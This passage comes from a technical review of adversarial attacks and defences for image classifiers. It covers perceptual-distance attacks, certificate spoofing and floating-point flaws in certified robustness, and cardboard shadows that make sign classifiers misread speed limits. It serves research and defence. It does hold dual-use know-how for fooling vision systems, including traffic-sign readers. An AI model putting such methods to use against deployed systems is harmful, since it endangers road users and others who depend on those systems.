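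An activation is the number a neuron computes for a given image. Xu, Tao and Zhang (2020), in *D2B*, assumed that activations deep in a network represent features such as shapes and local patterns. An attack that changes each activation only a little should then barely alter the visible content, even if individual pixels change a lot. Their attack, D²B (for "deep distribution bound"), therefore limits the activations at a chosen point in a reference network instead of capping pixel changes. The reference network can differ from the network under attack.

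Activations have very different scales, so a change of 0.5 may be large for one neuron and negligible for another. To put them on a common scale, Xu and colleagues recorded each neuron's activations over the training images. Let Cᵢ(a) be the share of those images on which neuron i has an activation of at most a, and let aᵢ be its activation on the original image. On the attacked image, the activation must stay between

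lowᵢ = Cᵢ⁻¹(max(Cᵢ(aᵢ) − ε, 0)) and highᵢ = Cᵢ⁻¹(min(Cᵢ(aᵢ) + ε, 1))

Here ε is a share of the training images, not a pixel distance. Suppose a neuron's activations are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and ε is 0.1. An activation at the mean can then move by 0.25 in either direction. If the standard deviation were 100, it could move by 25. An activation two standard deviations above the mean can fall by 0.84 standard deviations, or rise as far as the distribution reaches. Xu and colleagues accept this extra room because the network probably responds little to further changes in an already extreme value.

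It also matters where the activations are measured. A ReLU turns all negative values into zero, so an attacker could push a neuron's input from −1 to −100 without changing the ReLU's output. Xu and colleagues therefore measured just before the ReLU, where the values roughly follow a normal distribution. Their reference network also sends information along two parallel routes, a main path and a shortcut around it. Limiting only the main path leaves the shortcut unconstrained, and limiting each route separately lets two permitted changes add up to a large one. Limiting the sum of the two routes produced the most natural-looking images.

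The attacker can change only pixels, so there is no simple way to return a stray activation to its limit, as PGD does with a stray pixel. D²B uses a barrier loss instead, a penalty that rises steeply near the limit. For each neuron it is

100,000 · r²⁰⁰

where r is the share of the permitted movement that the neuron has used. The penalty is below 0.0001 at r = 0.9, about 13,000 at r = 0.99 and about 730,000 at r = 1.01. It works almost like a hard cap, whereas the Shadow Attack's penalties start with the first small change. In a test with tight limits, 97% of the images stayed within them. When Xu and colleagues clipped the activations instead, none did.

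They tested D²B on ImageNet against an adversarially trained network, counting a success when the correct label was missing from the network's top five. For comparison they used BIM, which is essentially PGD without the random start, with an l-infinity cap of about 10/255. Each row gives the norms of the perturbations and how often people took the attacked image for the real one:

| Attack | Success rate | l2 | l-infinity | Taken for real |
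|---|---|---|---|---|
| BIM | 58% | 14.5 | 0.04 | 30% |
| D²B, tight limits | 61% | 6.7 | 0.11 | – |
| D²B, loose limits | 97% | 21.8 | 0.22 | 41% |

D²B succeeded about as often as BIM with less than half the l2 norm, but it changed some pixels almost three times as much. It concentrated its changes where the photograph already had detail, such as fur, and left plain backgrounds mostly unchanged.

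The human figures come from a study in which 246 online participants saw an original and its attacked copy for five seconds and chose the one that looked real. If nobody could tell them apart, participants would pick the original half the time. With the loose limits, they picked it in 59% of pairs, so the changes were hard to spot but not invisible. For one D²B setting against an undefended network, they picked it in 50%. The participants weren't asked what the images showed, so the study provides only indirect evidence that the attacked images kept their original labels.

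D²B takes its limits from data, so it doesn't need a separate weight for roughness or colour. Users must still choose some settings by hand, including the reference network, the layer and ε. D²B also limits each neuron separately, although neighbouring neurons usually change together. With one reference network, some attacked images showed a checkerboard pattern. Xu and colleagues largely removed it by adding a smoothness penalty with a hand-picked weight, the same kind of penalty the Shadow Attack uses.

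### A ball measured by LPIPS

Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, replaced the pixel norm with LPIPS (learned perceptual image patch similarity), an image distance that other researchers had introduced in 2018. To compute it:

1. Run both images through a classification network and record the activations at every layer.
2. At each position in a layer, scale the activations across all channels so that together they have length 1.
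3. Divide each layer's values by the square root of its number of positions, which keeps large layers from dominating.
4. Join everything into one long vector φ(x) for each image, and take the straight-line distance between the two vectors.

In symbols,

d(x, x′) = ‖φ(x) − φ(x′)‖₂

The original LPIPS also weights the activations to fit human judgements. Laidlaw and colleagues left these weights out, so the only learned parameters in their version are the network's own. The attacker maximises the loss over all images x′ with d(x, x′) ≤ ε.

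They built two attacks for this purpose. Perceptual PGD works like ordinary PGD, but measures each step by how far it moves φ. If J is the Jacobian of φ with respect to the pixels, the best small step has the direction (JᵀJ)⁻¹∇L, which favours pixel changes that raise the loss a lot while moving the activations little. Computing this inverse for a real network takes too much compute, so the attack approximates the step.

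The stronger attack, the Lagrangian Perceptual Attack (LPA), maximises

L(x′) − λ · max(0, d(x, x′) − ε)

The penalty is zero inside the bound and grows steadily outside it. LPA starts with λ = 0.01 and multiplies it by ten whenever a round of optimisation ends outside the bound. After five rounds, it moves any image still outside back to an LPIPS distance of at most ε.

To check LPIPS against human perception, Laidlaw and colleagues showed online participants an original image and an attacked copy in random order, each for one second, with a blank screen for a quarter of a second in between. Participants then said whether the images were the same or different. They collected about 14,000 answers on 2,800 pairs, covering seven attacks at three strengths each. When LPIPS used AlexNet, an early image classifier, the average LPIPS distance for an attack correlated at 0.94 with the share of "different"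 answers.

This is a strong result for comparing attacks, but each data point is an average over many images, so it shows less about how well LPIPS works on any single image. It seems to conflict with the experiments of Sen and colleagues, who found that a distance between activations was badly wrong for scattered red dots. The seven attacks included nothing like those dots, and an average over typical attacks can hide failures on unusual ones.

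### Training inside the LPIPS ball

Perceptual adversarial training (PAT) follows the usual recipe for adversarial training, but generates its training images with a faster version of LPA. The LPIPS distance can come from a separate AlexNet or from the very network in training, in which case the distance changes as the network learns. The table gives the accuracy in per cent of CIFAR-10 networks after different kinds of training. The warping attack shifts parts of the image slightly, the recolouring attack remaps its colours, and "all four" counts only images that survive every attack to its left:

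| Training | Unaltered | l-infinity, 8/255 | l2, 1.0 | Warping | Recolouring | All four | LPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Against l-infinity | 86.8 | 49.0 | 19.2 | 4.8 | 54.5 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| Against l2 | 85.0 | 39.5 | 47.8 | 7.8 | 53.5 | 4.0 | 0.3 |
| Against the worst of all four | 84.0 | 25.7 | 30.5 | 40.0 | 63.8 | 21.4 | 1.1 |
| PAT, own network | 82.4 | 30.2 | 34.9 | 46.4 | 71.0 | 21.9 | 2.1 |
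| PAT, AlexNet | 71.6 | 28.7 | 33.3 | 64.5 | 67.5 | 27.8 | 9.8 |

PAT with AlexNet did best against the four attacks together, although it was trained on none of them. It was more accurate under warping than a network trained specifically against warping, which scored 53.9%. Compared with standard l-infinity training, its ordinary accuracy was 15 points lower and its accuracy under the l-infinity attack was 20 points lower. On a 100-class subset of ImageNet, the best PAT network had 32.5% accuracy against those four attacks and a fifth together, while l2 training had 12.3%.

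Laidlaw and colleagues attribute the transfer to the shape of the LPIPS ball. Attacks that are about equally noticeable to people have similar LPIPS distances but very different pixel norms, so a single moderate LPIPS bound can cover them all, whereas a pixel norm would need an impractically large ε. If so, many images from the four attacks probably lay in or near the region that PAT had covered, even though PAT hadn't trained on the attacks themselves. The tests didn't include the Shadow Attack, so they don't show how PAT would fare against large, smooth changes in brightness.

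The last column shows accuracy under LPA, which fell to 9.8% for the best CIFAR-10 network, slightly worse than guessing among ten classes, and to 2.4% for the best network on the ImageNet subset. PAT thus did better against attacks outside its training than against a thorough search of an LPIPS ball. This may be partly because PAT trains with a faster attack that skips the search for a good λ.

Later work confirmed that defences against many attacks at once are weak. In *MultiRobustBench*, Dai, Mahloujifar and colleagues (2023) tested 16 defended models from this line of research, in which they include PAT. They used nine kinds of attack, including LPIPS-bounded ones, at 20 strengths each. Average robustness had improved, but every model did worse than random guessing against its worst attack. The worst of 180 attacks is a harsh standard, since that attack may be too strong for any model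 to do well. Dai and colleagues therefore also divide each model's accuracy by the best accuracy they could obtain against the same attack.

### Fooling the distance itself

A distance computed by a neural network is itself vulnerable to adversarial examples. Ghildyal and Liu (2023), in *Attacking Perceptual Similarity Metrics*, started with 12,227 sets of three images, a reference and two distorted copies. For each set, all five human judges had agreed on which copy was closer to the reference. They then perturbed the closer copy until the metric ranked it as more distant. PGD and other standard attacks could reverse the ranking of every metric tested, including LPIPS, with small changes. Perturbations computed for LPIPS also fooled other metrics whose internals the attack didn't use.

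*R-LPIPS* (2023) reports a similar weakness. Changing each pixel value by at most 0.05, or about 13 of 255 steps, was enough to produce a large LPIPS distance between images with the same content. The paper proposes a hardened version of the metric, which gave small distances for these images.

In both studies, the attacks make the distance too large, so a defender who trains inside an LPIPS ball misses some changes that people would hardly notice. The opposite error, a small distance for a change that alters the true label, would be more harmful, as the MNIST digits showed for pixel norms. The human study by Laidlaw and colleagues offers some reassurance, because people noticed LPA images, which are optimised under an LPIPS limit, about as often as the distance predicted. But LPA searches for classifier errors, not for the most visible change within the limit.

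In *LipSim*, Ghazanfari, Araujo and colleagues (2023) showed that newer metrics built on vision transformers are also vulnerable, and proposed a metric with a provable guarantee. Their metric uses a network whose output never moves further than its input in the l2 norm, which limits how much a small perturbation can change the measured similarity. The guarantee holds within an l2 ball of pixels, so it still relies on the norm that perceptual metrics were meant to replace.

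Some attackers have put a similarity measure directly into the objective. Nafi, Rahaman and colleagues (2025), in *DASH*, blend the images produced by ten existing attacks, most of them norm-bounded, and feed the blend into another round of the same attacks. They learn the blending weights by minimising

1.3 · p(y | x′) + (1 − SSIM(x, x′))

where p(y | x′) is the network's confidence in the correct label and SSIM is structural similarity, which is 1 for identical images. LPIPS serves only to score the results. Against three adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks, DASH caused errors on 97.6% to 99.8% of images.

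The older attack by Carlini and Wagner, which penalises the l2 norm, did almost exactly as well on these networks and had a higher SSIM. When a filter such as JPEG compression processed the attacked images first, DASH's success rate stayed above 97%, while the older attack's fell to between 62% and 70%. Optimising a perceptual score made the attack more resistant to filtering, but by that same score it was no less visible than an attack with a well-tuned norm penalty. Nafi and colleagues judged visibility by automatic measures, including SSIM, which Sen and colleagues had found unreliable.

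### Certificates for named transformations

None of these perceptual distances comes with a certificate for the classifier. A defender who knows which transformation to expect can get one by changing the kind of randomness in randomized smoothing. *TSS* (Li, Rimanic and colleagues, 2020) developed this approach, called transformation-specific smoothing. For brightness, the classifier votes over copies of the image, each made lighter or darker by adding the same random amount to every pixel. That amount is drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation τ.

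Brightening an image by b₁ and then by b₂ is the same as brightening it once by b₁ + b₂. An attacker who changes the brightness therefore only shifts the distribution of copies, as δ does in ordinary smoothing. The certified radius has the same formula, with τ in place of σ, but it bounds the change in brightness instead of the l2 norm of δ.

With τ = 0.4 and pB = 1 − pA, a vote share of about 84% certifies all changes up to 0.4. On a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, a change of 0.4 has an l2 norm of about 155, far above the ceiling of 3.81 for ordinary smoothing with σ = 1.0 and 100,000 copies. This larger bound is possible because the attacker controls one number instead of about 150,000. The certificate assumes plain addition, without clipping values to the range from 0 to 1.

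Rotation is harder because a computer has to interpolate between pixels, so two turns of 15° don't give quite the same image as one turn of 30°. Li and colleagues rotate the image to many sample angles and use ordinary noise to get an l2 certificate for each rotated image. If the samples are close enough together, every angle in between gives an image inside one of the certified balls. The whole range is then safe if all the samples receive the same label.

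The table shows the share of test images with a certified correct label, and the accuracy of an undefended network under attack:

| Transformation | CIFAR-10, certified | CIFAR-10, undefended | ImageNet, certified | ImageNet, undefended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness ±40% | 87.0% | 42.6% | 70.0% | 18.4% |
| Brightness and contrast ±40% | 82.4% | 9.6% | 61.4% | 0.0% |
| Rotation ±30° | 63.6% | 21.4% | 30.4% | 37.0% |

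For brightness and contrast, these gains are large and backed by a proof. Rotation on ImageNet is the exception. The smoothed classifier scored 37.8% under attack, almost the same as the undefended network, and smoothing sharply reduced accuracy on unaltered images, to 46.2%. *GSmooth* (2022) extends certificates to more complex transformations. Its accuracy is similar to that of Li and colleagues on blurring and shifting, and slightly lower on rotation and scaling.

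None of these families covers a free-form shading pattern. The brightness and contrast family turns each pixel value x into eᵏ(x + b), with the same k and b across the whole image, so pixels that start with equal values end with equal values. The grey ramp from the earlier example darkens the left edge of a picture and lightens the right. It makes equal pixels at opposite edges differ, so no choice of k and b can reproduce it. Blurring, rotating and scaling can't reproduce it either, because they can't darken one side of an evenly coloured image.

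A defender could in principle apply the same method to a fixed set of smooth patterns, adding random amounts of each pattern to copies of the image and taking a vote over the copies. These additions combine as simply as brightness changes do, so the proof would still hold. But the certificate would cover only shading composed of those patterns. With enough patterns to build any perturbation, the method would become ordinary l2 smoothing, with its small radii. An attacker could in principle spoof a transformation certificate, just like an l2 certificate.

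### Real shadows on traffic signs

An unrelated attack, also known as the Shadow Attack, uses actual shadows and does not involve certificates. In *Shadows can be Dangerous*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2022) use a piece of cardboard to cast a shadow on a traffic sign so that a classifier misreads the sign. The attacker can only send images to the classifier and read its confidence scores.

A computer program first plans the shadow. It converts a photograph of the sign to LAB, a colour format that separates lightness (L) from two colour components (A and B), and multiplies L by a factor k inside a triangle. In a set of real shadow photographs, shaded areas had on average 0.43 times the lightness of their surroundings, while A and B changed little. The program then adjusts the triangle's corners by particle swarm optimisation, which moves many candidate triangles towards the best positions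 found so far.

With k = 0.43, this simulated attack succeeded on 98.23% of test images from LISA, a set of American signs, and on 90.47% from GTSRB, a set of German ones. It needed an average of about 91 queries on LISA and 127 on GTSRB. With a much fainter shadow, at k = 0.70, it still succeeded on 73% and 67% of the images, respectively. Zhong and colleagues left out photographs in which the sign was already dark.

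For the physical tests, Zhong and colleagues optimised the triangle over copies of the photograph with randomly varied brightness, blur, viewing angle and shadow strength. They then filmed a 25 mph sign outdoors while moving towards it. The classifier misread the sign in all 220 frames, and in 96% of them it classified the sign as 35 mph. In a dark stairwell with a flashlight, it misread between 95% and 100% of the frames for each of four signs. The tests covered few signs, and in the outdoor test a person marked the sign's position in every frame, which a car's software would have to do automatically. The method also needs a single strong light source. Zhong and colleagues call the shadows stealthy but report no test with human viewers.

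These shadows would incur larger penalties than the smooth grey changes of Ghiasi and colleagues. A triangle of shade has hard edges, which increase squared total variation. Real shade also removes a share of the light, so on a red surface the red value drops much further than the blue one, which increases the colour penalty.

As a defence, Zhong and colleagues retrained the networks with random shadows on the training images. The share of signs that withstood the attack rose from under 2% to 41% on LISA and from 10% to 26% on GTSRB, with almost no loss of accuracy on unattacked images. In *Shadows Aren't So Dangerous After All*, Wang, Mayor and colleagues (2022) added a black-and-white map of the image as a fourth channel alongside the three colour channels. One version of the map marks edges, and another marks whether each pixel is brighter than a weighted average of its immediate surroundings.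 A shadow darkens a pixel and its neighbours together, so the second map changes little except along the shadow's border.

With the edge map and training on random shadows, 78% of GTSRB signs withstood the attack at k = 0.43, compared with 77% for the brightness map. Accuracy on unaltered signs with the edge map was about 98%. Wang and colleagues consider this a starting point, insufficient for a critical task like reading road signs.

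They also recast the attack as an l-infinity problem. Lightness runs from 0 to 100, so multiplying it by k changes it by at most 100|k − 1|. If a matrix M converts LAB to ordinary colour values, the size of the change to the image is at most

ε = ‖M‖ · 100|k − 1|

Wang and colleagues use this ε to set the strength of standard norm-bounded attacks on their defence. However, the reformulation is of little use for certification. The standard conversion from LAB isn't linear, so no single matrix describes it exactly, and the resulting ball is too large. A shadow with k = 0.43 lowers a white pixel from 1 to about 0.4 in each colour channel, a change of roughly 153 of 255 steps. Changes of this size, more than half the range, can turn any sign uniformly grey, so no useful certificate could cover the whole ball.

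## Later attacks on certified classifiers (2022 to 2026)

A spoofed certificate is valid, but the classifier has given the image the wrong label. From 2022 onwards, researchers described two other ways certificates can fail their users. Rounding errors can make a program report a larger radius than the theorem allows, so the certificate is false. A correct certificate can also help an attacker, because it shows how far an image must be perturbed before its label can change. GhostCert (2025) returned to spoofing and obtained large radii for wrong labels with much smaller perturbations than the Shadow Attack's.

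### Certificates that rounding makes false

The proofs behind certificates assume exact real numbers, but computers round numbers to a fixed number of binary digits, 24 or 53 in the two common formats. Rounding errors matter most when a certified radius is already as large as it can be. For a two-label classifier with a flat boundary, the radius |w·x + b| / ‖w‖ is the exact distance from the image x to the boundary, so any overestimate includes images with the other label.

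Jin and colleagues searched for such images in three steps:

1. Find the direction in which the boundary is closest. For a flat boundary this is w. A ReLU network consists of flat pieces, so there they used the gradient of the difference between two labels' scores and recomputed it as the image moved.
2. Move the image in that direction by the computed radius.
3. Try many neighbouring floating-point images, which differ only in their last digits, and keep any that gets a different label without exceeding the computed radius.

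PGD misses these images, because the gap between the true and the computed radius can lie in the 13th decimal place.

Rounding also affects the computed norm of the perturbation, so Jin and colleagues counted successes in two ways. The lenient count uses the norm as computed, while the strict count uses an upper bound on the true norm. On random linear classifiers, the attack succeeded about 50% of the time by the lenient count and about 5% by the strict one. They also trained 45 linear classifiers, each to tell two handwritten digits apart. The attack succeeded against 44 of them by the lenient count, on up to 23% of images, and against 11 by the strict count, on at most 0.16% of images. Only a success by the strict count proves that the certificate was wrong, so false certificates did occur for these trained classifiers, but rarely.

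Jin and colleagues used only the lenient count for neural networks. The verifier β-CROWN wrongly approved 53 of 2,078 attacked images, and a verifier based on integer programming wrongly approved 1,531 of 9,671. The attack's success rate reached 21% against randomized smoothing on MNIST, although the certificates were supposed to fail with probability at most 0.1%.

Jin and colleagues recommend interval arithmetic, which carries a lower and an upper bound through every operation and rounds both outwards. If a program reports the lower bound as the radius, all its certificates are true. On the random linear classifiers, this cut the attack's success rate to zero. Subtracting a small safety margin from every radius is not reliable, because rounding errors grow with the number of operations. In one constructed case, the error in the computed radius reached about 1,000.

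Smoothing has a further weakness, which Voráček and Hein (2022) described in *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetic*. When a computer adds noise to a pixel value and rounds the sum, the last digits keep a trace of the original value. Their simplest example is a base classifier that looks at a single value x:

f(x) = 1 if (x − a) + a = x, and 0 otherwise, with a = 210/255

The equation always holds in exact arithmetic. In floating-point arithmetic, it holds for practically every noisy copy of a but only 46% of the noisy copies of 0. With σ = 0.5 and 100,000 copies, smoothing certifies label 1 around a up to a radius of 1.26, or 1.9 with the usual confidence bound. But the smoothed classifier gives label 0 to the value 0, which is only 0.82 from a.

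The theorem fails here because it relies on the noisy copies of two nearby images overlapping, and on a computer they may barely overlap. Suppose at least half of a CIFAR-10 image's 3,072 values are above 4/255, and σ is 1. Each of those values has a neighbour, at most 2/255 away, for which the probability that a noisy copy of the original value could also be a noisy copy of the neighbour is below 0.99. Replacing 1,536 values with these neighbours produces an image that looks the same, but the probability that a noisy copy of the original image could also be a noisy copy of the new one is below 0.99¹⁵³⁶, or about one in five million.

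Voráček and Hein extended the trick to a classifier that recognises noisy copies of particular photographs. On 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images divided into two classes, it had a certified accuracy of 100% at a radius of 3, although every image had an adversarial example within a distance of 1. They warn that a company could hide such a classifier inside an ordinary one to pass a regulator's test on known images, much as car makers cheated on emissions tests. For the ordinary classifiers they examined, their corrected procedure gave almost the same radii as the flawed one, with almost no extra computation. The main danger is therefore letting the party under inspection supply the network, and there is little reason to doubt the radii in published research.

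An attacker can also leave the network alone and tamper with the noise. According to *Machine Learning needs Better Randomness Standards* (2023), manipulating the random numbers can raise the certified radius, which hides a weakness, or lower it, which makes the classifier useless. The attacker needs access to the software or hardware that does the certifying, which an outside supplier might have.

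Even if a verifier rounds carefully, the network in use can compute different results from the one it verified. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) explain in *No Soundness in the Real World* that the result of a floating-point sum depends on the order of the additions. In the format with 53 binary digits of precision, 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ gives 0 when evaluated from left to right, but 2⁵³ − 2⁵³ + 1 gives 1. Different processors and software libraries add in different orders, and sometimes the order varies from run to run.

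Szász and colleagues turned this into a backdoor for an MNIST network. A small group of neurons computes such a sum and switches the network to wrong answers when the result indicates a particular number format or order of additions. One altered network was 98.11% accurate in one format and 0.11% accurate in the other. They then tested eight verifiers in ten configurations. All ten missed the backdoor triggered by the number format and another triggered by a rare order of additions, though the second never activated in the environments they tried. Interval bounds are reliable in practice if they follow the deployed network's exact order of additions, number format and rounding, which requires knowing all three. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026) examines the same problem for certificates based on a limit on how fast the network's output can change.

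### How a correct certificate helps an attacker

If the arithmetic behind a certificate is right, no image within the certified radius R has a different label, so an attacker gains nothing by searching there. Cohen and colleagues had already used this in 2019 to test their own defence, looking for adversarial examples only beyond R. On ImageNet, they found one within 1.5R with probability 0.17 and within 2R with probability 0.53.

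*Et Tu Certifications*, which Cullen, Liu and colleagues presented at the conference ICML in 2024, builds a full attack on this idea. Its aim is the opposite of the Shadow Attack's: the smallest perturbation that changes the label, whatever radius the wrong label gets. With pA and pB for the vote shares of the two leading labels, the attack first moves the image along the gradient that narrows the lead:

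xₜ₊₁ = xₜ − s · ∇(pA − pB) / ‖∇(pA − pB)‖, with s > R(xₜ)

The step s must be longer than the certified radius at the current image, because any shorter step would keep the old label. The attack also picks a step that lands outside the certified balls from all earlier steps, within preset limits on the step size.

After the label changes, the certificates work in the attacker's favour. The attacked image now has a certificate for the wrong label, so the attacker can move it back towards the original x₀ by slightly less than its radius without losing that label:

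xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + s · (x₀ − xₜ) / ‖x₀ − xₜ‖, with s < R(xₜ)

For example, if the attacked image is 1.5 from the original and has a certified radius of 0.4, some image about 1.1 from the original must also carry the wrong label. A new certificate for that image may allow another step toward the original. The certificates guarantee that each step keeps the wrong label, whereas an ordinary attack has to shrink the perturbation by trial and error.

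The headline figures are that the attack found smaller adversarial examples 74% more often than comparable attacks, with a median norm more than 10% lower. The detailed results compare it with PGD and three other attacks on smoothed classifiers. The table shows how often the certificate-guided attack and PGD succeeded, the median l2 norm of their successful perturbations, and how often the guided attack found the smallest perturbation of all:

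| Data set | σ | Success, guided / PGD | Median norm, guided / PGD | Guided attack smallest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.5 | 90% / 91% | 2.02 / 2.17 | 73% |
| MNIST | 1.0 | 97% / 99% | 2.23 / 2.62 | 97% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.5 | 91% / 92% | 0.83 / 0.92 | 87% |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.0 | 96% / 99% | 1.26 / 1.46 | 92% |
| ImageNet | 0.5 | 63% / 82% | 1.14 / 2.05 | 84% |
| ImageNet | 1.0 | 52% / 91% | 1.43 / 3.42 | 63% |

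The table doesn't show how the team arrived at 74%. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, where both attacks succeed about equally often, the median norm falls by 7% to 15%. On ImageNet it falls by about half, but the guided attack fails on many images that PGD can change. The medians cover only successful attacks, so part of the drop may come from leaving out the harder images. The gain at σ = 1.0 is smaller relative to each image's certified radius, which the guided perturbations exceed by 157% and those of PGD by 188%. The saving in time is clearer, with the guided attack taking about 5 seconds per image on ImageNet and PGD about 50.

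Developers can use the same attack to check how much a certificate understates the distance to the nearest image with another label. On CIFAR-10, the attack's perturbations were on average 56% longer than the certified radius R, so that distance is typically between R and about 1.6R.

The attack accepts only images for which the wrong label also gets a certificate, since an image right on the boundary would have a radius of zero and look suspicious. These certificates are technically spoofed too. But the second stage pushes the image back towards the boundary, so their radii are probably small, and a system that requires a minimum radius would reject many of these images. The Shadow Attack's images would be more likely to pass.

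Cullen, Liu and colleagues advise defenders to keep both certificates and vote shares secret, because anyone who knows σ can recompute the radius from the vote shares. Their attack beat the alternatives even with a rough guess at σ. In a later position paper, Cullen and colleagues argue that only people with trusted access to the model should see certificates, and that the absence of a certificate is the only reliable information for a user. However, secrecy has limited value because an attacker who has the network can compute the certificates, and one who doesn't can train a substitute with more effort.

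Maho, Furon and Le Merrer (2022), in *Randomized Smoothing under Attack*, found that the settings that give large certificates differ greatly from those that stop attackers without access to the network while preserving accuracy. A defender who tunes σ for the best certified radius may therefore be poorly protected against the attacks that a public service is most likely to face. *Certifiable Black-Box Attacks with Randomized Adversarial Examples* (2023) constructs a random distribution of altered images and proves that a draw from it will fool the classifier with at least a chosen probability. Smoothing with σ = 0.25 doubled the number of queries needed, but the attack could still guarantee a 90% chance of success for at least 87.2% of its distributions.

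### GhostCert's mask and norm limit

None of this shows whether an attacker can get a large certificate for a wrong label with a small change. In the two published ImageNet examples, the Shadow Attack's perturbations were seven to nine times the minimum distance, which left plenty of room for smaller ones. Vo and colleagues designed GhostCert to find them. They published it in November 2025 and presented it at the AAAI conference in 2026.

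GhostCert drops the Shadow Attack's three penalties. It goes back to a hard limit on the l2 norm and adds a limit on where in the picture the change may go. The attacker, who knows the network and σ, first builds a mask:

1. Compute a saliency map S, which gives each pixel a number from 0 to 1 for its influence on the label. For convolutional networks, Vo and colleagues use GradCAM, which works from gradients. For transformers, they use the network's own attention weights.
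2. Divide the image into regions with Segment Anything, a model that outlines objects and their parts. Keep regions of more than 300 pixels, and treat all the pixels outside every region as one more candidate.
3. Give each region M the score Σ M·S / (Σ M + Σ S), where M is 1 inside the region and 0 elsewhere.
4. Combine the five regions with the highest scores into the mask m.

The score is highest for regions that match the salient area in both size and position. Suppose S is 1 on the salient pixels and 0 elsewhere. A region that covers exactly those pixels scores 0.5. One that contains them all but is twice as large scores 0.33, as does one that covers only half of them. The saliency map alone would be a poor mask, because its blurred shape does not follow the edges of objects. A perturbation that stops at an object's outline has its edge where the photograph already has one.

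Inside the mask, the attack maximises the loss over N noisy copies, where ⊙ multiplies pixel by pixel:

maximise Σᵢ L(f(x + ξᵢ + m ⊙ δ), y) over δ, subject to ‖m ⊙ δ‖₂ ≤ ε

The limit ε is 2, 4, 6, 8 or 10. In each round, the attack takes a small step along the gradient, rescales δ to length ε and erases everything outside the mask. For a targeted attack, it lowers the loss of a chosen wrong label instead of raising the loss of y.

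The untargeted version's loss only drives the noisy copies away from the correct label, whereas the Shadow Attack drives them all toward one chosen wrong label. The classifier might therefore abstain because the copies receive different labels. The large radii the untargeted version obtained show that the copies often receive the same label anyway.

GhostCert's experiments may have used different settings from the published ones. The published algorithm rescales δ to length ε in every round, even if δ is shorter, and the listed step size is 0.0001. With these settings, the first round would stretch a single gradient to a length of 2 or more, and each later step would change its direction by a few thousandths of a degree, so GhostCert would be close to a one-step attack.

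### Success rates and abstentions

Vo and colleagues attacked three defences on ImageNet:

- a single smoothed ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network, with σ = 0.25, 0.5 and 1.0
- a smoothed ensemble of three such networks, which averages their scores, at the same noise levels
- DensePure, which cleans each noisy copy with a diffusion model before a large transformer classifies it, with σ = 0.25 and 0.5

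For each defence and noise level, they chose 100 images that the classifier had labelled correctly and certified. These covered 94 to 97 classes on average. They ran GhostCert and both the original and the bounded Shadow Attack on them. Certification used 1,000 noisy copies of each image, which caps the certified radius at 0.62, 1.23 and 2.46 for the three noise levels.

Against the single network, GhostCert succeeded more often than either version of the Shadow Attack at every noise level, and its spoofed radii approached or exceeded those of the original images. The difference in success rate was largest against the ensemble, where GhostCert's untargeted attack succeeded about 100% of the time at σ = 0.25, while both versions of the Shadow Attack levelled off at 40%. At σ = 1.0, every attack's spoofed radii on the ensemble were smaller than the original ones, though GhostCert's were still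 the largest of the attacks.

The untargeted rates have the same weakness as the 2020 success rates, because the appendix's formula counts abstentions as successes. The main text defines success as misclassification. The rate of about 100% therefore shows that GhostCert could remove nearly all the ensemble's correct certificates, but the number of wrong certificates may be lower.

The targeted results don't have this problem, because they count only images with a certificate for the attacker's chosen label. They also cover an attacker who needs a particular label, a case that Ghiasi and colleagues left out. To avoid picking convenient targets, Vo and colleagues took each image's target label from the next image in the data set that had a different label. On the ensemble at σ = 0.25, GhostCert succeeded on more than 80% of images, and the Shadow Attack on just over 20%. This is the best evidence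 that GhostCert produces spoofed certificates more reliably than the Shadow Attack. At higher noise levels, the targeted success rates were much lower for all the attacks, although GhostCert still had the highest.

For the targeted attacks on the single network, Vo and colleagues also report how often the classifier abstained, which they count as a successful denial-of-service attack. The table gives these rates in per cent for the two attacks with an l2 limit:

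| l2 limit | GhostCert, σ = 0.25 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1.0 | Bounded Shadow Attack, σ = 0.25 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 84 | 8 | 14 | 8 | 9 |
| 4 | 20 | 68 | 12 | 31 | 18 | 18 |
| 6 | 16 | 52 | 21 | 25 | 29 | 23 |
| 8 | 4 | 38 | 34 | 24 | 29 | 35 |
| 10 | 2 | 45 | 45 | 21 | 38 | 39 |

An abstention usually means that the correct label has lost its majority but no other label has gained one. At σ = 0.25, GhostCert's abstentions almost disappear at the larger limits, where most images get the target label. At σ = 1.0 they rise with the limit, because even a norm of 10 often isn't enough to give another label a majority. The 84% abstention rate at σ = 0.5 with a limit of 2 is hard to explain. With the same limit, the rate is only 8% at the noise levels on either side, and Vo and colleagues give no reason for the difference.

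### What the mask contributes

To see whether saliency matters, Vo and colleagues replaced the mask with simpler ones. They used 20 images and the ensemble at σ = 0.5. The table shows success rates in per cent:

| Where the change may go | Untargeted, limit 2 | Untargeted, limit 10 | Targeted, limit 2 | Targeted, limit 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five most salient regions | 35 | 90 | 0 | 30 |
| Three most salient regions | 25 | 90 | 0 | 15 |
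| Seven most salient regions | 30 | 90 | 0 | 35 |
| Five random regions | 10 | 45 | 0 | 0 |
| A random half of all pixels | 33 | 90 | 0 | 5 |

Choosing whole regions at random works badly, presumably because the regions often miss the object. But in the untargeted attack, choosing a random half of the pixels works as well as using the saliency mask. Saliency helps only in the targeted attack with the largest limit, where success rises from 5% to 30%, a difference of about five images out of 20.

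GhostCert's untargeted advantage over the Shadow Attack therefore probably has little to do with saliency. A more likely reason, which Vo and colleagues also mention, is that the Shadow Attack has to balance its loss against three penalties. This would explain why the Shadow Attack's bounded version falls behind at equal norms. Running GhostCert without a mask would test this explanation directly, but the ablations don't include such a run. The mask may still matter for appearance, because scattered pixels look like speckle and an outlined region may not. In a user study, participants preferred GhostCert's images to the Shadow Attack's.

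### Two photographs in numbers

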